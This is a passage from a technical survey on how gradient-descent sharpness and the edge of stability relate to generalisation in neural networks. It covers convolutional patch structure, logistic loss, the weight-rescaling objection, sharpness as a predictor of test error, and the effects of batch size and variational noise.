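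The two cases used the same network, initialisation and learning rate of 0.4, and therefore the same sharpness ceiling of 5. Each had 50 inputs and noise of variance 1. On the sphere, the network quickly fitted the noise, and its error against the true function was 1.02. On data lying along 20 lines, the error was 0.07. In another experiment, with 30,000 examples, gradient descent soon fitted noisy labels on random Gaussian inputs, but on MNIST images it resisted fitting them for tens of thousands of steps.

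Standard preprocessing puts images close to a sphere, yet convolutional networks still generalise well on them. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* Each convolutional neuron receives small patches of the image, so the relevant g comes from the set of all patches. A flat boundary can easily separate one whole image from the others, but one patch may be hard to separate from all other patches. For data spread evenly on a sphere and patches that are small relative to the input, they prove a gap of roughly n^(−1/6), where fully connected networks have no useful guarantee. The protection disappears if a flat boundary can isolate individual patches, but patches of CIFAR-10 images were hard to isolate this way. Like the rest of this theory, the result covers networks with one hidden layer.

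### Cross-entropy

With logistic loss, even the one-input guarantee fails. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take n equally spaced inputs with arbitrary labels and construct a network that classifies every example correctly with margin γ. Its sharpness is at most of order

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

For 30 examples and γ = 20, this expression is about 0.00004. It is so small because cross-entropy loss has almost no curvature where the network is very confident, which is also why sharpness falls late in training with this loss. A network that is confidently wrong about the true pattern can therefore have arbitrarily low sharpness.

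Qiao and Wang recover part of the guarantee. They show that a ceiling on sharpness again limits how much the learned function bends, and leads to near-optimal error rates, where the true probabilities are not close to 0 or 1 and assuming the network already generalises modestly. They also prove that networks with bounded coefficients cannot overfit in this setting. Both results rely on a condition besides the ceiling to keep the network from becoming too confident.

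### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised a well-known objection to any link between sharpness and generalisation. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same constant, changes the sharpness but not the function. The same happens in the scalar network with loss ½(xy − 1)², where the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function because they have the same product, but the sharpness is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

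The objection shows that high sharpness is not evidence of a bad function. The bounds above still hold, because they only infer limited bending from low sharpness. Rescaling leaves the product |ac| unchanged, so 1 + 2∫|f″|g is a lower limit on the sharpness of every set of weights that computes f exactly on the training data. Qiao and Wang note that rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. Mulayoff and colleagues therefore call a function stable if at least one set of weights that computes it is stable. In their experiments, the lower limit was close to the sharpness of the flattest weights that compute the function.

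### Sharpness as a predictor of test error

The flatter of two trained networks often does not have the lower test error, as one might expect it to if flatness caused good generalisation. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers showing that some flat minima generalise badly and some sharp ones well, and concludes that low sharpness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

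The theory in this section gives reasons to expect a poor correlation between sharpness and generalisation. At the edge of stability, sharpness is close to 2/η whatever the data, so runs with the same learning rate have nearly the same sharpness but can generalise very differently, as they did for the sphere and the 20 lines. Comparing runs at different learning rates mostly measures the effect of η, which was U-shaped in the tent experiment. The bounds also apply to every function in the stable region, including many that training never reaches, so they can exclude some functions but do not rank those that remain.

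Tuci and colleagues replace the largest eigenvalue with a measure that uses the whole Hessian. They consider training that keeps moving within a bounded set of weights instead of settling at a point. Small differences between two runs grow along some directions and shrink along others, at rates that for gradient descent depend on all the eigenvalues. From these rates they compute a dimension for the set, which can be much smaller than the number of weights, and prove that it bounds the worst generalisation gap within the set. This dimension can distinguish between networks that have the same sharpness.

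### Small batches

Some of the good generalisation that people attribute to large learning rates may come from small batches. The function-space bound still holds with small batches, because a minimum that is stable under random batches must also have a full-batch sharpness of at most 2/η. Nacson and colleagues say that batch size and initial weights might tighten the bound, but that their effect seems secondary in practice.

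That may underestimate the effect of batch size. Small batches can hold the full-batch sharpness well below 2/η. For an exact fit, the allowed bending is (S − 1)/2, so halving a large S roughly halves the allowed bending. The full-batch experiments above show that the learning rate can smooth a function without batch noise, but not how much this effect contributes to a large network's performance.

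Other kinds of noise may also affect how regular the learned function is. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) applies the same kind of weighted bending measure to variational training, which learns a probability distribution over the weights and estimates the loss from random draws. In an experiment with three training points and η fixed at 0.05, the learned functions became less regular as the number of draws per step increased, so 2/η alone cannot explain the difference.
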